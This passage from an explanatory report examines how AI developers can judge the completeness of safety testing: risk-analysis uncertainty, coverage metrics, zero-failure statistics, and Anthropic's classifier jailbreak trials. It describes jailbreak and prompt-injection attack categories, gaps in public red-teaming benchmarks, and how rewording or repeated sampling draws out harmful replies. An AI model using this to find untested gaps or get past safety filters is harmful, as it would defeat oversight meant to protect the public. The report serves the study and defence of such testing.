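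| New technology or a novel use of it, significant time pressure, and cost or schedule at least equal to safety | about 4 |
| The same, with extreme time pressure and a very hierarchical management | up to 9 |

They consider it typical for analysis of a complex system with little or no operating experience to miss four times as much risk as it calculates. If analysts calculate a risk of 1 in 1,000 for such a system, a planner should assume a total risk of about 5 in 1,000.

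These multiples are rough. Each rests on a few systems, mostly rockets, and nobody had done a full risk analysis for the earliest rockets, so Benjamin and colleagues had to infer the known risk from the record of failures. They also warn that the multiples apply only where the known risk comes from a full analysis. A developer who has examined only three of many risks therefore cannot estimate the total risk by multiplying the known risk by five.

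### What the nuclear regulator does

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission often has to decide whether a plant may change its design or operation on the strength of a calculated risk. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, set out how the plant's operator and the regulator should handle what the calculation does not settle. ("PRA" stands for probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts list accident scenarios and calculate their combined probability.) They separate three kinds of uncertainty that come from limited knowledge:

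- Parameter uncertainty is about the numbers that go into the calculation, such as how often a pump fails. Analysts give each number a range of values with probabilities, and carry those ranges through to the result.
- Model uncertainty arises when experts do not agree on how to represent something, such as how a pump's seals behave when they lose cooling. Analysts try different assumptions and see whether the decision would change.
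- Completeness uncertainty comes from causes of risk that the analysis leaves out.

Some omissions are deliberate. A plant's analysis may leave out earthquakes, or accidents that happen while the reactor is shut down. The operator can extend the analysis, change its proposal so that the missing part no longer matters, or show that the missing part is too small to affect the decision. It can show this with a bounding analysis, which checks that even the worst credible outcome would add a negligible amount to the risk. If the operator leaves out something relevant without a good enough reason, the regulator will probably not accept the application as one based on risk.

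This method works only for an omission that somebody has noticed. Drouin and colleagues write that unknown ways of failing "cannot be addressed analytically", by probabilities or any other calculation. The regulator relies on protections that do not depend on a complete list for these failures. Defence in depth means several layers of protection, so that one unexpected failure does not lead straight to a disaster. Safety margins make equipment stronger than the calculated minimum. Monitoring after a change gives the operator a chance to notice that something is going wrong.

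All three can work against a hazard that nobody foresaw, but none is guaranteed to. The cooling systems at Browns Ferry appeared to provide defence in depth until a single fire disabled several of them. An operator who cites several layers of protection should therefore show that no single cause is likely to defeat them together, which takes some of the same imagination as listing the hazards.

### Putting a number on unknown causes

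Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, think that analysts can put a number on unknown causes. They argue that a calculation with no entry for unknown causes already contains a number for them, which is zero. Their method adds a branch called "unknown failure causes" to the fault tree, much like the "other" category that Kaplan and Garrick defended. A system fails if a known cause or an unknown cause makes it fail, so

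P(total) = P(known) + P(unknown) − P(known) × P(unknown)

The last term avoids counting twice the cases in which both kinds of cause occur. It assumes that known and unknown causes are independent. Everett and Dezfuli defend this on the grounds that engineers have studied the known causes well enough for the remaining ones to be probably unrelated. Rearranging gives

P(unknown) = (P(total) − P(known)) / (1 − P(known))

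In Everett and Dezfuli's example, the analysis finds a 0.1 probability of failure from known causes, while experience suggests that the total is 0.3. The formula then gives 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, for unknown causes. They also run a simulation that treats both inputs as uncertain, with means of 0.1 and 0.3, and assumes that P(known) and P(unknown) are high or low together, since a badly run organisation might raise both. The simulation gives a mean of about 0.23 for unknown causes, more than twice the known risk.

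The arithmetic is simple, but the result depends heavily on the total that the analyst starts with. With the known risk still at 0.1:

| Belief about the total | Implied risk from unknown causes |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 0.50 | 0.44 |

The analyst estimates the unknown risk by subtracting the known risk from what they believe the total risk to be. This doesn't show what the unknown causes are, but it can reveal an error. If the calculated known risk is higher than the supposed total, at least one of the two figures must be wrong.

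The formula also gives a strange answer if engineers make a system safer but the analyst doesn't update the total risk. Suppose the engineers halve the known risk from 0.1 to 0.05, and the analyst leaves the total at 0.3. The implied unknown risk rises from 0.22 to 0.26, as if the repair had created new hazards. Everett and Dezfuli avoid this by revising the belief about the total in light of the analysis. To do so, they must also judge what share of the total risk such an analysis usually finds. In their example, that share averages 0.3 and is also uncertain.

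The total therefore has to come from prior belief about similar systems. Everett and Dezfuli do not see this as much of a restriction. They say that someone with no belief about the total would have no grounds even to suspect unknown causes, and that most engineered systems evolve from earlier ones. The failure rate of launch vehicles has never fallen much below 1 in 200 per launch, so it is reasonable to doubt that a new design will do better than 1 in 500.

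This is a good answer for rockets. It is less convincing in general, because people can have good reason to suspect that a list is incomplete without any idea how much risk is missing. For instance, a reader who learns that a team spent one afternoon on its hazard list should distrust the list, but has no total to put into the formula.

### What a new AI model resembles

Statisticians call the group of similar cases behind such a belief a reference class. A new rocket has a fairly natural one, since each launch is a separate event and people can usually agree on whether it failed. A general-purpose AI model might belong to several:

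- The developer's own earlier models are the closest match in design. They are a good guide to frequent problems such as jailbreaks, but a poor one to catastrophes, because none has caused one and each new model can do things that the earlier ones could not.
- Ordinary software updates are very numerous and nearly all harmless. The CrowdStrike outage shows that the exceptions can be severe, but most software does not plan or act on its own.
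- New, complex technologies in their first years include the rockets, of which more than a quarter failed in early launches. But a rocket can fail in its main task without endangering the public, so that rate says little about how often a new technology causes a catastrophe.

A developer could get almost any total for catastrophic risk by choosing among these classes, and it has a motive to choose the second. The best it can do is probably to name the class it used, explain why, and show how another would change the result. If the result changes by a factor of a thousand, readers should know that the estimate reflects the choice of class far more than anything the developer measured.

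Using a multiple from Benjamin and colleagues does not require an estimate of the total number of hazards, and their description of new technology developed under time pressure fits AI development well. Suppose a developer has examined eight pathways to catastrophe and put their combined risk at 1 in 10,000. If the missed risk is four times that, the total risk is 1 in 2,000, and if it is nine times, the total is 1 in 1,000. But nobody has tested these multiples on AI, where the analysis of known risks is much less mature than it was for the Shuttle, so even nine may be too low. The multiples also include no separate allowance for the chance that the whole argument is flawed.

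The nuclear regulator's approach does not need a reference class. An AI developer can give a model only the access its task requires, ensure a person can stop it, and watch for behaviour nobody predicted. These measures can limit the harm from a cause nobody listed, but the misconfiguration in Anthropic's tests shows that they can fail unnoticed.

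## What coverage percentages measure in software tests and red-teaming

Coverage is the share of a defined set of items, such as lines of code or types of attack, that testing has reached. A reader can learn very little from "95% coverage" until the developer names the set, because an item missing from the set cannot lower the figure.

The denominator can also shrink without anyone noticing. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes an automated gate that controlled whether new versions of a program could be released. On one run, a database was not ready, so one part of the gate ran neither of its two checks and another ran six of its eight. The gate counted failures only among the checks that produced a result, found none, and reported a pass. This went on for about two weeks. Jeon's repair compares the number of checks that ran with the number that should have run, and blocks the release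 if any are missing. The repaired gate immediately failed the same six-of-eight result.

### A program with 100% coverage that still fails

Programmers usually measure coverage by how much of the code their tests run. This invented four-line program splits a restaurant bill, with £10 off for members in groups of more than five:

```
def price_each(total, people, member):
    if member and people > 5:
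        total = total - 10
    return total / people
```

Three common measures give it full marks after four tests:

- Statement coverage is the share of statements that the tests run. One test is enough here: a member in a group of six with a £70 bill. The program runs every line and correctly returns £10 each.
- Branch coverage, or decision coverage, is the share of outcomes that the tests try at each decision. The first test tried only "yes" on the second line, so the tester adds a member in a group of four.
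- Modified condition coverage requires every combination of the conditions within a decision. The second line has two conditions, which makes 2² = 4 combinations. Two non-members, in groups of six and four, complete the set.

All four tests pass, but the program still crashes if somebody enters zero people, because it cannot divide by zero. None of the three measures has an item for that input. If the restaurant's real rule was "five or more", the second line would be wrong too. Every test ran that line, but none had exactly five people.

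Code coverage doesn't measure whether a test checked the results. A test suite that ran every line and ignored the results would still have 100% line coverage.

### Whether higher coverage catches more faults

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied five large Java programs. They drew 31,000 random sets of tests in fixed sizes, each from the tests that developers had written for one program. They scored each set by mutation testing, in which a tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small deliberate fault, and counts how many of the faults the tests catch.

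Test sets with higher coverage generally caught more faults. But a larger set has higher coverage and more chances to catch a fault, and among sets of the same size, the correlation between coverage and faults caught was much weaker. For the program Joda Time, it fell from at least 0.80 to roughly zero. For Apache POI, under one scoring method, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. Stricter measures of coverage predicted fault detection no better than statement coverage did. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage helps developers find neglected parts of a program but is a poor target.

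The study's conclusion depends partly on how it scored the tests. One score counted only faults in code the tests ran, which leaves out the most obvious way coverage could help, by reaching more faults. That score generally had a low correlation with coverage, while a second score that counted all the faults had a moderate one.

Holmes later co-wrote *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which rejected the method of comparing randomly chosen test sets of a fixed size. The team objected that developers do not set out to write a fixed number of tests, or pick them at random. They also pointed out that coverage and size rise together, so holding size fixed will weaken the correlation between coverage and fault detection even if coverage is what matters.

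Chen and colleagues then ran an experiment closer to practice, using 231 real faults. They went through the developers' tests in random order and kept only those that reached new code. The resulting sets caught more faults than random sets of the same size. But when they removed tests from sets that caught a fault, without reducing coverage, many of the sets no longer caught it. Two sets of tests can therefore have the same coverage even though only one finds the fault.

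Language models now write many tests, and Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) studied about 101,000 of them, from 11 models, in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* When the models worked from correct code, those whose tests had higher branch coverage also caught more real bugs, with a correlation of 0.86. That correlation is based on only 13 data points (11 models, some run in two modes). Among sets of tests from a single model, the correlation was typically below 0.2.

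The correlation was also weak when the models worked from code that already contained the bug, which is when a developer most needs the tests. In one example, a function should have treated two pieces of text as equal but did not. The model read the faulty code and wrote a test requiring the wrong answer. That test raises coverage because it runs the faulty line, but it passes only while the bug remains.

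Coverage is less informative when most test suites score highly. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), most test suites had close to 100% line coverage, but their ability to catch deliberately inserted faults varied. The correlation between line coverage and fault detection was only 0.11.

A tester can measure coverage against something closer to what the program is supposed to do. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) measures how much of the written request for a program its tests exercise. With three tests, increasing coverage of the request from none to all raised the chance of catching a fault by 15 or 39 percentage points on one benchmark, depending on which model measured the coverage. On another benchmark, the gain was 7 or 9 points. The gain shrank on both benchmarks as the number of tests grew.

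### Neuron coverage

Code coverage is of little use for a neural network, which runs much the same code for every input. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons (its basic computing units) that at least one test activates above a chosen threshold. In three small networks, a standard set of 10,000 images of handwritten digits activated 58% to 84% of the neurons. The paper presented neuron coverage as a good measure of how comprehensive the testing was.

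The neuron coverage percentage depends on the activation threshold, which the tester picks. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes several finer measures, such as one that divides each neuron's range of outputs into sections and counts how many the tests reach. But a fault may depend on many neurons acting together, and a few very different inputs could activate every neuron while leaving nearly all combinations untested.

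Early optimism about neuron coverage did not last. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that coverage had only a limited correlation with how hard a network is to fool with small changes to its input. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (October 2026) still described the use of these measures on transformers, the networks behind current language models, as "largely unexplored". A developer who quoted neuron coverage for a chatbot would have little evidence that a higher figure meant a safer model.

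### Turning known attacks into a grid

For red-teaming, the natural denominator for a coverage percentage is a list of attacks. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough public attempt at such a list in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*. They used a language model to extract 6,366 mentions of attacks from 932 research papers. Many were the same attack under different names (one had 29), and merging these left 2,521 distinct attacks. They sorted the attacks into a taxonomy of 507 types, including 106 they added themselves that no paper in the collection had mentioned.

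They then arranged the attack types in a grid. Its four rows are the attacker's goals: getting harmful text, taking control of the system's tools, extracting private information, and disrupting the service. Its six columns group techniques by the defence they get around. For example, one column covers disguised requests that a filter fails to recognise, and another covers instructions planted in documents that the model will read. Each attack type goes in one of the 24 cells.

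Iyer and colleagues placed three public benchmarks on this grid. HarmBench, which tests whether a model will produce harmful text, covers four cells in the first row, two of them only partly. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test models that use tools, cover two cells in other rows. Together the three benchmarks cover at most 6 of the 24 cells. They state that the benchmarks share no cells, but their table shows InjecAgent and AgentDojo covering the same two.

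The headline figure of 25% depends heavily on how one counts:

| What counts | Covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cells reached at least in part | 6 of 24 | 25% |
| Cells reached in full | 4 of 24 | 17% |
| Attack types in cells reached at least in part | 409 of 507 | 81% |
| Attack types in cells reached in full | 278 of 507 | 55% |

The 81% is high because most published attacks try to get harmful text, which is what HarmBench tests. Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells, since a target may have few published attacks only because few researchers have studied it. That is reasonable, but it treats all 24 cells as equally important, and nobody has shown that they are. The 81% is also not the share of attack types that the benchmarks test, since HarmBench has 18 attack methods in four cells that hold 364 types.

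Other checks support the main finding. Three more benchmarks covered no additional cells. One was AdvBench, the source of the 520 prompts in the earlier example of a bounded claim. A different language model re-sorted 200 of the attacks and chose the same row for 94.5% of them and the same cell for 80.5%. None of the six benchmarks tests disruption of the service or attacks on a model's internal workings, however one divides the grid. Both kinds of attack exist, and one published service-disruption attack made models generate up to 46 times as much text as normal.

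The audit covers only public benchmarks. Developers may have private tests that reach many more cells, so the audit does not measure any particular company's coverage.

The grid is also incomplete. Iyer and colleagues found no attack in their papers that used planted documents to extract private information, so they left that cell empty, yet InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test it, along with only one other cell. Iyer and colleagues also estimate that about 18% of newly reported attacks add something to the taxonomy, so a developer who covered every type in it today would probably fall below 100% as soon as somebody updated it.

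### Many variants of one prompt

A large number of tests can make red-teaming look more thorough than it was. Suppose a tester writes ten harmful requests and rewords each one 100 times. If the model refuses one version, it will probably refuse most of the others, so the 1,000 prompts provide much less information than 1,000 unrelated ones. Statisticians have a standard formula for samples that come in clusters like this:

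effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of prompts, m is the number of variants of each request, and r is the correlation between the results of two variants. With n = 1,000, m = 100 and r = 0.9, the effective number is 1,000 / 90.1, or about 11. For estimating how often the model fails, rewording the original ten prompts adds about as much information as one new prompt would. Rewording may still help find the rare wording that gets past a refusal.

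Diversity measures try to detect this kind of repetition. A common approach is to convert each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculate how far apart the prompts are on average. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, built a system that searches for prompts that make a model fail, and required it to keep its prompts diverse and to cover six categories of failure. They then removed each requirement in turn:

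| Requirements | Failures found | Categories | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 47 | 6 of 6 | 0.81 |
| No diversity requirement | 39 | 4 of 6 | 0.42 |
| No coverage requirement | 44 | 2 of 6 | 0.78 |

Without the diversity requirement, the system kept producing similar prompts and found fewer failures. In the bottom row, the prompts were almost as diverse as before and the system found almost as many failures, but those failures all fell into two categories. A report that gave only the number of failures and the diversity score would not have shown this. The experiment involved one main model, and small differences such as 47 against 44 may be due to chance.

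Wei and colleagues count a category as covered only if the system finds a failure in it, so "6 of 6" means that it found at least one failure in every category. Tests of a model with no weakness in one category could never reach full coverage. Wei and colleagues also chose the six categories themselves, so a failure outside those categories would not change the score.

### Estimating what testing has not reached

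A coverage percentage measures how much of a list has been tested, but testers can also learn something about unlisted failures from the failures they have already found. If nearly every new failure is of a familiar type, the same tests will probably find few new types, but they will probably find more if many types have turned up only once.

Good and Turing turned this intuition into an estimate. Ecologists use it to judge the probability that the next animal they catch belongs to a new species. The computer scientist Marcel Böhme applied it to software in *STADS* (2018), short for "Software Testing and Analysis as Discovery of Species". Here a "species" can be any kind of behaviour that testers can recognise and count, such as a type of failure.

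Suppose a developer draws 2,000 prompts at random from a large pool, and the model fails on 150 of them. Reviewers sort the failures into 20 types, six of which appeared only once. Then

chance that the next failure is of a new type ≈ 6 / 150 = 4%

This works because a failure picked at random from the 150 has a 6 in 150 chance of being the only one of its type. Any of those six would have looked new if it had arrived last.

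The model fails on 7.5% of prompts, so the chance that the next prompt reveals a new type of failure is about 4% of 7.5%, or 0.3%. That sounds small. But if a million users sent prompts like those in the pool, the developer should expect about 3,000 failures of types that its testers had never seen. The estimate does not reveal whether these would belong to one type or to hundreds. (Capture–recapture, by contrast, estimates how many items two searches have missed.)

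The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The tester draws each prompt independently from the same pool, and nobody changes the model. Human red-teamers break this assumption, because they learn from each success. If they repeat an attack that works, types that had appeared once will appear again, and the estimate will be too low.
- The reviewers sort failures consistently. If they merged the six rare types into larger ones, the estimate would fall to zero without any new testing. The attack with 29 names shows how easily people can make the opposite mistake.
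- Users send prompts like those in the pool. The estimate does not cover a kind of request that the pool lacks.
- All new types matter equally. In fact, the next one might be a rude reply or help with a weapon.

Six is also a small number to base an estimate on, so the true chance could easily be half or twice as large.

Testers can also use the method when they have seen no failures. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that a first error would itself be a new species, so the chance of discovering an error can be no higher than the chance of discovering any new species. This limit takes into account the variety of harmless behaviour that the tests produced as well as the number of failure-free trials. The paper also gives formulas for how far the remaining risk would fall with more tests, which could help a developer decide when to stop.

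### The case for coverage figures

A defender of coverage could reply that much of this criticism is about using it to grade how good the testing is. Coverage is more reliable for finding gaps. Tests cannot find a bug in a line of code they never run, and good benchmark results provide no evidence about attacks that disrupt a service if none of the benchmarks tests for them. Low coverage is therefore strong evidence that testing is incomplete, although high coverage does little to show that nothing was missed.

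Coverage also helps testers decide what to do next. Chen and colleagues caught more faults by adding tests that reached new code, and Wei and colleagues' system neglected four of its six categories when nothing required it to cover them. Ordinary coverage treats every item as equally worth testing, so Google has developed a measure called Productive Coverage, according to *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026). An AI developer could likewise give priority to the cells of an attack grid where a successful attack would do the most harm, and leave out attacks on tools if its model has no tools.

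A developer can also use coverage to track its testing over time, if it reports the counts. Suppose its tests reach 18 of 24 cells in March. By September, researchers have discovered new techniques, the grid has grown to 30 cells, and the tests reach 20. Coverage has fallen from 75% to 67%, even though the tests reach two more cells. If the developer had kept using the March grid, it could have reported a rise and ignored the new techniques.

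Attack success rates are even harder to compare. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that two such rates are comparable only if they measure comparable things, which depends on the attacker's goals, the conditions of the attack and the definition of success. For example, a tester who counts an attack as successful if any of 50 attempts works will report a higher rate than one who allows a single attempt, even on the same model. A fall in a developer's rate since last year may therefore reflect an easier test rather than a safer model.

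## What a test without failures does and does not show

If a developer gives a model several hundred dangerous prompts and it refuses every one, the result puts an upper limit on how often the model can plausibly fail. This limit is easy to calculate, but it holds only under conditions that red-teaming often doesn't meet.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that the model fails on any one prompt, and n the number of prompts. If the trials are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the chances in another, the chance of no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

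(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, which gives the shortcut 3/n, known as the rule of three. Kaur credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who published "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?" in a medical journal in 1983.

For the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 0.57% on the failure rate, or one reply in 174, which is the figure in the earlier example of a bounded claim. For 2,100 prompts, the size of the largest of eight test suites that Kaur examined, the limit is 0.14%, or one in 701. A failure rate of 0.57% would still mean 5,700 harmful replies if a million users each sent one similar prompt.

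The 95% describes the test method, which would have less than a 5% chance of producing no failures if the true failure rate were above the limit. It is not the probability that this particular model's rate is below the limit. That probability also depends on how likely such a rate was before the test.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) shows how to report a null result. The evaluation procedure it describes had 20 chances to accept a signal that was not there, and accepted none. The paper gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-positive rate, compares it with a tolerance of 20% set in advance, and warns against concluding that the procedure has no false positives.

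The same formula also gives the chance that a model with a known failure rate would pass without a single failure. Kaur calls this false certification:

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 81% | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

A model that fails once in every 1,000 prompts would pass all of AdvBench more often than not. A developer would need 2,995 prompts to keep the chance of such a model passing below 5%.

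### How far a clean run should change a reader's mind

Kaur also calculates how much a clean run should shift a reader's beliefs. The calculation compares two possibilities: the model fails at some worrying rate p, or it is safer and fails half as often. The likelihood ratio is the chance of the result under the first possibility divided by its chance under the second. For n prompts without a failure, it is

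[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

A ratio of 1 would mean the test provided no information. With 520 prompts and a worrying rate of 1 in 1,000, the ratio is 0.77, so a reader who thought the two possibilities equally likely before the test should lower the probability of the worse one only from 50% to 44%. If the worrying rate is 1 in 100, the ratio is 0.07, and the same reader should lower it to about 7%.

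Kaur works at a security company's research lab, but these figures follow from standard formulas that anyone can check. The paper's most surprising finding is that a clean run can be stronger evidence than an observed failure. With 520 prompts, this happens when the worrying rate is above about 0.13%:

| Worrying rate | Effect of no failures on the odds | Effect of exactly one failure |
|---|---|---|
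| 1% | 13.7 times towards safer | 6.8 times towards safer |
| 0.2% | 1.7 times towards safer | 1.2 times towards worse |
| 0.1% | 1.3 times towards safer | 1.5 times towards worse |
| 0.01% | 1.03 times towards safer | 1.9 times towards worse |

The finding is correct but weaker than it sounds. Above a failure rate of about 0.27%, even one failure in 520 prompts is evidence for the safer possibility, because the worse model would probably fail more often. At 1%, then, a clean run and a single failure both favor the safer possibility, and the clean run is only the stronger evidence. A clean run outweighs a failure that favors the worse model only at rates between about 0.13% and 0.27%. A failure that the testers can reproduce also settles whether the model can produce the harmful reply at all, which no number of clean runs can do.

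Kaur turns the formulas into the number of independent prompts, all without a failure, that a developer would need:

| Aim | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double the odds that the model is safer | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Keep false certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Raise those odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
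| Raise them a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

How far a test should shift the odds toward safety depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, Kaur's decision rule requires the test to shift the odds by a factor of 100.

The figures for shifting the odds depend on the assumption that a safer model fails half as often. If it never failed, a tenfold shift at 1 in 1,000 would take 2,302 prompts instead of 4,602. The difference is real but small compared with the tenfold increase from each column to the next.

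Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as the most that a developer could feasibly run. If the worrying rate is below about 1 in 72,000, a run of that size without failures cannot even double the odds. Ten times as many prompts would make that threshold ten times lower. Kaur does not claim to know which catastrophic harms are this rare, since hardly anyone has measured their rates. For any that are, a larger benchmark is a poor use of money, and the developer needs another kind of evidence. The developer could count a milder, more frequent failure, such as a partly useful answer to a dangerous question, but would then have to show how it relates to the serious one.

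Showing that a new model is safer than an old one is harder still. A developer would need about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

### Prompts that are not separate trials

All these figures assume that prompts are independent draws, but variants of one request are not independent. If AdvBench consisted of 52 families of ten similar prompts, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, the earlier formula for clustered samples would divide its 520 prompts by 1.9 (the design effect), making them equivalent to about 274 independent ones. The 95% limit would rise from 0.57% to about 1.1%. The formula is only approximate for failures this rare, so Kaur recommends a statistical model that includes the families directly.

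Failures cluster in practice. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports an experiment in which several models answered each prompt three times. For 81.7% of prompt-model pairs, none of the three replies failed, while several prompts produced a failure every time. Treating the three replies to each prompt as independent trials would therefore give an upper limit on the failure rate that is too low.

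Messages in adaptive red-teaming are even less independent. If an expert sends 100 messages, each based on the previous reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as a single trial. Repeating it requires a different person to start again, with no knowledge shared between the two. After five campaigns without a success, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 45% on the chance that another would succeed, however many messages each contained.

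### Prompts that are not like real use

A benchmark result without failures puts a bound on the rate of harm in real use only if the benchmark is similar enough to real use, and small differences can matter a great deal. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model reword each of 309 harmful questions in 25 ways that were not meant to trick the model being tested. The rewording often changed the chance of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated 1 in 8 million chance, approximately, of giving a harmful reply. For the worst of the 25 rewordings, the chance was 28%. The first figure is too small to check by ordinary sampling, but a developer who tested only the original wording would almost certainly have seen no harmful reply.

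Users can also repeat a question. Angell and colleagues gave five small open models 313 harmful questions. With randomness switched off, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them. When they switched randomness on and collected 10,000 replies to each question, 74% of the questions had at least one harmful reply.

Errors by the automated judge could explain part of that rise. A judge that wrongly flagged one reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to 63% of safe questions after this many replies. But the same judge flagged only 17.9% of the questions for another model, Olmo-3-7B, so a constant error rate cannot explain most of the 74%.

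The result is consistent with the rule of three, which gives an upper bound on the failure rate per reply. Someone determined to get a harmful answer cares about the chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success.

### Anthropic's trials of its filters

Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers show how a failure can turn up after testing has found none. The classifiers are filters that check users' requests and the model's replies and block dangerous content. Anthropic tested whether anyone could find a "universal jailbreak", a single strategy that gets past the safeguards for nearly all questions in a dangerous field.

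*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic first ran a two-month trial with a prototype. In the trial, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but participants did extract some harmful information. None of them got more than six answers as detailed as those of an unguarded model.

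Anthropic then held a public demonstration from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. For five days nobody answered all eight questions. On the last two days four participants did, and Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case.

| | First trial | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
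| Participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours | over 3,000 | about 3,700 |
| Questions | 10 | 8 |
| Participants who got detailed answers to all | 0 | 4 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1, plus 1 borderline |

The two trials are hard to compare because they used different questions and Anthropic had revised the filters in between, as the prototype refused too many harmless requests. The demonstration also graded answers automatically, so participants knew at once whether an attempt had worked. A real attacker would rarely have that feedback. The results therefore don't show that another 3,700 hours would have broken the prototype.

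Still, the first result was weaker evidence than 3,000 hours of testing might suggest. If each participant counts as one trial, zero successes among 183 people puts an upper limit of 1.6% on the success rate. The demonstration produced one universal jailbreak among 339 people, a rate of 0.3%, which is well below that limit. At that rate, all 183 people would fail about 58% of the time. If all four participants who answered every question count as successes, the figure is about 11%. This is only a rough guide, since participants differ in skill and may share ideas. But it shows that no jailbreak in the first trial and one in the second would have been unsurprising even if nothing had changed between them. When Anthropic published the first result, it said that the filters might not prevent every universal jailbreak.

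In January 2026, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* described a stronger system. Red-teamers made 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours and found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. Anthropic expresses this as 0.005 discoveries per thousand queries, which fairly describes how much effort the discovery took. It is not a failure rate to which the rule of three applies, because the attempts were not independent.

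Anthropic made a similar claim about its model Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026 with filters against misuse in cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), government agencies, outside organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic added that someone would probably find one eventually.

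Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, and the company suspended the model for everyone. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) traced the order to a possible jailbreak that Amazon researchers had reported.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls that jailbreak minor and says that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, but it names the models, so others can check. It also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and restored access on 1 July. As of 30 June, nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. The original claim was therefore still true, but it had never covered narrow jailbreaks, and the government acted on one of those.

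### Checking that the test can find a failure

A test can also find no failures because the testers were not very good. Elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's worst behaviour or full abilities, can fail because the testers gave up too soon, lacked the right tools or didn't know the subject. Adding more prompts of the same quality will not fix these problems.

Testers can check whether a test detects a fault by running it on a positive control, a system known to have that fault. For example, a developer might train a copy of its model to help with a dangerous task, then have a red team examine the copy and the original without knowing which is which. If the team finds nothing wrong with either, its clean result for the original is no evidence that the model lacks the fault.

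The control lets the developer estimate how often a faulty model would produce a clean result, which is one term in the likelihood ratio. If a red team exposes nine out of ten faulty models, the estimate is about 10%. That estimate is uncertain. Even if the team exposed all ten, its true miss rate could be as high as 26%, by the exact version of the rule of three.

Anthropic's automated tests of its classifiers included something close to a positive control. Anthropic ran 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the classifiers. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time without them and 4.4% of the time with them. Since the prompts could break the unprotected model, the lower rate is evidence that the classifiers blocked attacks that would otherwise have worked. But a complete lack of classifiers is easy to detect, so this control doesn't show whether the same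 prompts would expose a classifier with one subtle weakness, the kind that the winners of the public demonstration presumably found.

A good control has to resemble the fault that worries the developer, and if nobody has seen that fault, people can only guess what the control should look like. The developer also needs to know how often the test would reject an acceptable model. Kaur considers this rate even harder to estimate, because estimating it requires a model that everyone agrees is safe enough.

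### Models that recognise a test

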